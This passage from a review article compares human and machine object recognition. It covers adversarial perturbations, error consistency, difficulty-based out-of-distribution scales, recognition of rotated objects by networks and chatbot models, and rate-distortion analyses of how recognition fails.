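The same arithmetic shows why people seemed so robust in tests with random noise. A random change of size 30 typically moves a picture only 0.08 in any one direction, so it hardly tests the directions that would mislead people. Geometry implies that people have adversarial examples of some kind, but it does not explain why perturbations made for networks push people towards the same class, or why ordinary networks are so much more sensitive than a monkey's neurons even when the pictures have the same number of pixels.

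The third explanation is that people only seem robust because nobody can attack them precisely. An attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly, but has to design attacks on people using a model that stands in for human vision. The monkey experiment supports this explanation, since the attacks became stronger as the model of the neurons improved. The success of attacks designed with adversarially trained networks also supports it, since these networks appear to be better stand-ins for human vision than ordinary ones.

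A fairer comparison would give the attacker direct access to neither the network nor the person. Gaziv and colleagues therefore tested their perturbations on a second network of the same type, trained separately. When the networks were adversarially trained, misleading people took perturbations about twice as strong as misleading the second network, so most of the apparent gap between people and models disappeared. With ordinary networks the gap remained, because the perturbations fooled the second network but had almost no effect on people. The figures of 85.3 and 52 per cent at a budget of 2 also come from an attack without direct access.

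Missing gradients therefore can't fully explain the weakness of ordinary networks. The comparison still favours people somewhat, because one network is a better stand-in for another than for a brain. A more direct test would adapt the perturbations to one person's answers over repeated sessions, as the team in the monkey experiment did with neurons. Guo and colleagues proposed such an experiment in 2022.

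## Do people and models fail on the same inputs?

A person and a model that each recognise 80 of 100 pictures may fail on the same 20 or on 20 different ones. This matters when a person checks a model's work, because someone who finds the same pictures hard will miss many of the model's mistakes. In most experiments, people and models share some of their errors, but fewer than people share with one another. A few recent models are exceptions on at least one task.

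### Measuring shared errors

Two observers count as agreeing on a picture when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Observers who are each right on 80 per cent of pictures will often agree by chance. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pictures and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent.

Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed in 2020 for comparing people with networks, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this chance level:

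κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two observers agree on 84 per cent of pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Here are some other possibilities for the same two observers and 100 pictures:

| Pictures both get wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when the two accuracies are equal, κ can be read as a share of copied results. If the second observer copies the first one's result on some share of the pictures and performs independently on the rest, κ equals that share. Copying half the results gives an agreement of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84, as in the example.

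When two observers differ in accuracy, κ cannot reach 1. In the 2018 experiments with uniform noise, people were right 45.6 per cent of the time and a network trained on clean pictures 6.2 per cent. Even if people had recognised every picture that the network did, κ would have been only 0.15. People usually have similar accuracies, so κ between two people can be higher. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that such differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency between people and models.

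The measure is also noisy. With 400 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the gap between people and models that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021. When Klein and colleagues recalculated those results with confidence intervals, people were still more consistent with one another than with the models, but every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers per observer, on a task hard enough that accuracy is around 75 per cent.

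### High accuracy with different errors

Li and colleagues found error consistencies between people and models of 0 to 0.4 on the six strange distortions of LAION-C, though the caption of their graph gives 0.15 to 0.45. Older models had scored in the same range on other pictures. The team concludes that models have caught up with people by using different strategies, and that better performance now indicates less human-like vision.

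The first conclusion is plausible, but κ alone doesn't establish it. Only one person classified each picture, so the team could not calculate how consistent people were with one another. If κ between people were also about 0.4, the best models would be failing much as another person would. Differences in accuracy also limit κ. Over all six distortions, ResNet-50 was right 19.9 per cent of the time and the average person 47 per cent, which caps κ between them at about 0.44.

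The silhouette experiment does have a human baseline, because the same ten people judged every picture. Athreya and Malladi calculated an average κ of 0.489 between pairs of people. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, four scored at least that high, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The other 30 typically scored a little under four fifths of the human figure. Accuracy was a poor predictor of how consistent a model's errors were with people's. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they were with one another.

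The evidence about any single model is weak because there were only 80 silhouettes, and scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. But the four leading models are evidence against the idea that a model must become less human-like as it outperforms people.

### A scale based on human difficulty

Error consistency depends on how hard the pictures are. Clear pictures produce too few errors to compare, and people and models can only guess at unrecognisable ones. Setting different distortions to the same strength level doesn't ensure equal difficulty, because level 5 blur may be much harder than level 5 low contrast.

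Xu and colleagues therefore use their own definition of OOD for people, which is based on added difficulty. To measure it, they first convert each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln[a / (1 − a)], which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. The score for one strength of one distortion is then

Δ = (mean logit, distorted − mean logit, undistorted) / standard deviation, undistorted

On undistorted pictures, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89 per cent accuracy), with a standard deviation of 0.28. If everyone recognises 80 per cent of a set of distorted pictures, the logit is 1.39, which is 2.7 standard deviations below that mean, so the score is −2.7. At 50 per cent, the logit is 0 and the score is −7.6.

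The team scored 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the 2021 experiments, and a statistical clustering method sorted the scores into four ranges:

| Range | Difficulty for people | How people's errors compare |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or no harder than undistorted pictures | Too few errors to compare well |
| Near-OOD | Moderately harder | People tend to fail on the same pictures, often with the same wrong answer |
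| Far-OOD | Much harder | People agree less, especially on the wrong answer |
| Extreme-OOD | Accuracy at chance | Hardly any agreement |

A set's difficulty predicted people's pattern of confusions much better than its type of distortion did, so two distortions that look nothing alike can cause similar mistakes if they are equally hard.

To compare people with 31 models, the team averaged error consistency with a second measure, misclassification agreement. This is how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the pictures they both got wrong, again corrected for chance. The two measures can differ, as they did at very low contrast, where people and models largely agreed on which pictures were hard but gave different wrong answers.

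The team divided each model's score by the score between people on the same pictures, so a ratio of 1 would mean that the model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another. None of the 31 models came close to 1. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were in the near-OOD range, but further from them in the far-OOD range. Models trained on pictures and text together did well in both. Xu and colleagues reverse the order of convolutional networks and transformers in their introduction, but their abstract and statistical tests match the order given here.

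The study's proposed explanation is that mild distortions leave both texture and shape intact, so a network that relies on texture can still fail where people do. Strong distortions destroy the texture, and the convolutional networks' errors then no longer resemble people's. The study didn't test this explanation, and accuracy may account for part of the change. Under strong blur and noise, the convolutional networks' κ was close to zero, but their accuracy had also fallen far below people's, which limits how high κ can be. The scale equalises difficulty for people but not for models. The model families also differed in training data, so the results can't be attributed to network design alone.

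None of the 31 models was a recent chatbot, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding that four chatbot models reached the human level on silhouettes.

### Objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested how well people and models recognise rotated objects, rather than blurred or noisy pictures of objects in their usual position. They rendered 51 3D objects, such as a folding chair and a lawn mower, upright and rotated, with no background. People and models chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

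Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and twelve others saw it for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering noise followed each picture. All 24 people later repeated the test with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
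| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the five networks lost about a third of their accuracy. Among the vision-language models, only the two Gemini models came close to people. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

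The choice of pictures put the networks at some disadvantage. The team selected the rotated pictures using EfficientNet, a strong network that it left out of the comparison. EfficientNet had got nearly half of them wrong, and for those the wrong option was its mistaken answer. But people also did better on the pictures that EfficientNet had got right, scoring nearly 100 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the best of the five networks.

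People shown an image for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the networks, but the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. All five networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, whereas most people got it right. Most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, but the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an object only briefly rely on its overall structure, while networks rely on its details, though they base this on a handful of pictures.

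The difference in errors is weaker evidence of different strategies than it seems. Pictures chosen because they fooled one network are likely to fool similar networks too, which raises agreement among the networks. The people's errors also varied more from person to person than the networks' errors did from network to network. If hurried people make partly random mistakes, no model could match them closely, whatever strategy it used.

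### What extra viewing time might do

A longer look helped people mainly with the rotated objects. Going from 40 to 150 milliseconds raised their accuracy by 18.6 points on these and by 7.8 on upright ones. Ollikka and colleagues discuss several processes that might need the time:

- The brain may need to gather more evidence, since coarse and fine details reach its visual areas at different times and every signal contains some noise.
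- Feedback from later visual areas may help. It probably begins after about 80 milliseconds, so the flickering noise could have interrupted it in the 40-millisecond test but not entirely in the other.
- Visual areas may exchange signals with other parts of the brain, including those that move the eyes to another part of the object. These exchanges probably start after 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the improvement between the two timed tests.

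The experiment can't separate these processes, because longer viewing allows more of each. It also doesn't show that feedback connections would help an artificial network. Gemini did almost as well as people, and the researchers don't know whether that came from its design, more varied training pictures, or exposure to the same 3D models online.

The improvement from 88.4 to 98.9 per cent may not be due to extra time alone. In the test without a time limit, no flickering noise followed the picture and both names were visible from the start. People had also already seen the pictures once, although the researchers expect this made little difference.

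### Gradual and abrupt failure

People and models may also differ in how their performance declines. In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) examined this using rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. They reanalysed about 168,000 human answers from the 2018 and 2021 experiments, along with the answers of 18 models.

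The theory asks how much information an observer needs in order to keep mistakes below a given level:

R(D) = smallest I(X;Y) for which the average cost of mistakes is at most D

X is the true category, Y is the answer, and I is the information the answer gives about the category. With 16 equally common categories and each mistake scored as 1, an observer needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits per picture to always be right, about 1.05 bits to be right half the time, and none to guess.

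Some mistakes are worse than others, so the team used the observers' answers to estimate a separate penalty for each one. If an observer often calls dogs cats, that mistake gets a low penalty. The team then calculated the curve of R against D and measured its curvature, meaning how unevenly the information needed changes along the curve. It interprets low curvature as gradual failure and high curvature as sudden failure.

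Most families of models had higher curvature than people, typically 1.3 to 2.2 times as high. For networks that use only small patches of a picture, it was about 29 times as high. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and had higher curvature. Vision transformers and networks trained on noisy pictures are clear exceptions to the paper's general claim that networks are more brittle than people. Vision transformers did not differ reliably from people in curvature, and networks trained on noisy pictures had lower curvature than people.

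Curvature is also an indirect measure, because it is calculated from the confusions at one strength of distortion rather than from how accuracy falls as the distortion grows. When Caglar and colleagues compared the two, systems with higher curvature tended to lose accuracy more suddenly under noise-like distortions but more gradually under other changes to the picture. The area under the curve was a better predictor, and systems with a larger area tended to lose accuracy more gradually.

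### Which categories get confused

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), a companion study by the same researchers, examined one-sided mistakes. If an observer labels 6 per cent of dogs as cats but only 2 per cent of cats as dogs, that pair of categories has an imbalance of 0.04. People had some imbalance in 71 per cent of pairs and models in 54 per cent, but the average imbalance among those pairs was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for models. People's mistakes were spread thinly over many pairs, while models often put many different objects into a few categories, and those categories changed with the distortion.

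The difference in size is the stronger finding because it also held between each individual person and the standard networks. The number of unbalanced pairs depends on the number of answers, since even a small difference counts, and the human figures combine several people's answers.

The models with the highest error consistency, such as CLIP, also differed from people in these ways. This is possible because κ depends only on whether each answer was right. Two observers can fail on exactly the same pictures and score 1, even if one calls all of those pictures bottles and the other spreads its wrong answers over ten categories.

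Caglar and colleagues also tried to connect one-sided mistakes with the shape of the rate-distortion curve. In the real data, most of the connection disappeared once they controlled for accuracy. Their main evidence that the pattern of mistakes matters apart from accuracy comes from simulations.

### What makes a comparison fair?

People scored 70 or 99 per cent on rotated objects depending on how long they looked, so there is no single human score for a model to match. A brief view followed by a mask makes sense for testing whether a network resembles the first stage of human vision. A test of whether people or models recognise objects better needs to give people as much time as they would normally take.

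The answer options also matter. Someone who has glimpsed an unclear shape can reconsider it on seeing the words "stretcher" and "matchstick". Vision-language models receive both names with the picture and may be able to reconsider in the same way. The five vision networks could not, because they score 1,000 classes and are not given the two options. Rewording the question also changed the results on the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet, lowering Gemini's accuracy from 95 to 91 per cent and raising GPT-4o's from 76 to 78.

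Prior exposure is harder to equalise. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the practice session so that students would not get used to those in the test. But researchers cannot control what people have seen before the experiment, and the makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data.

Even how researchers treat unusable replies can change a score. Ollikka and colleagues counted a model's reply as wrong if it named neither option, while Athreya and Malladi left out replies they could not interpret. People make comparable slips, and some of their errors on upright objects probably came from pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a name.

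In 2020, Chaz Firestone applied cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence to comparisons between people and machines. Performance is what a system does in a particular test, and competence is what it is capable of. A wrong key press lowers a person's performance but has nothing to do with their eyesight, and a person who fails to recognise a stretcher in 40 milliseconds may recognise it easily in two seconds.

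A test can also miss a weakness or exaggerate an ability. Tests that ask people to name what they see miss their slight sensitivity to perturbations. A model that identifies a hidden boat from the water around it seems better at recognizing boats than it is.
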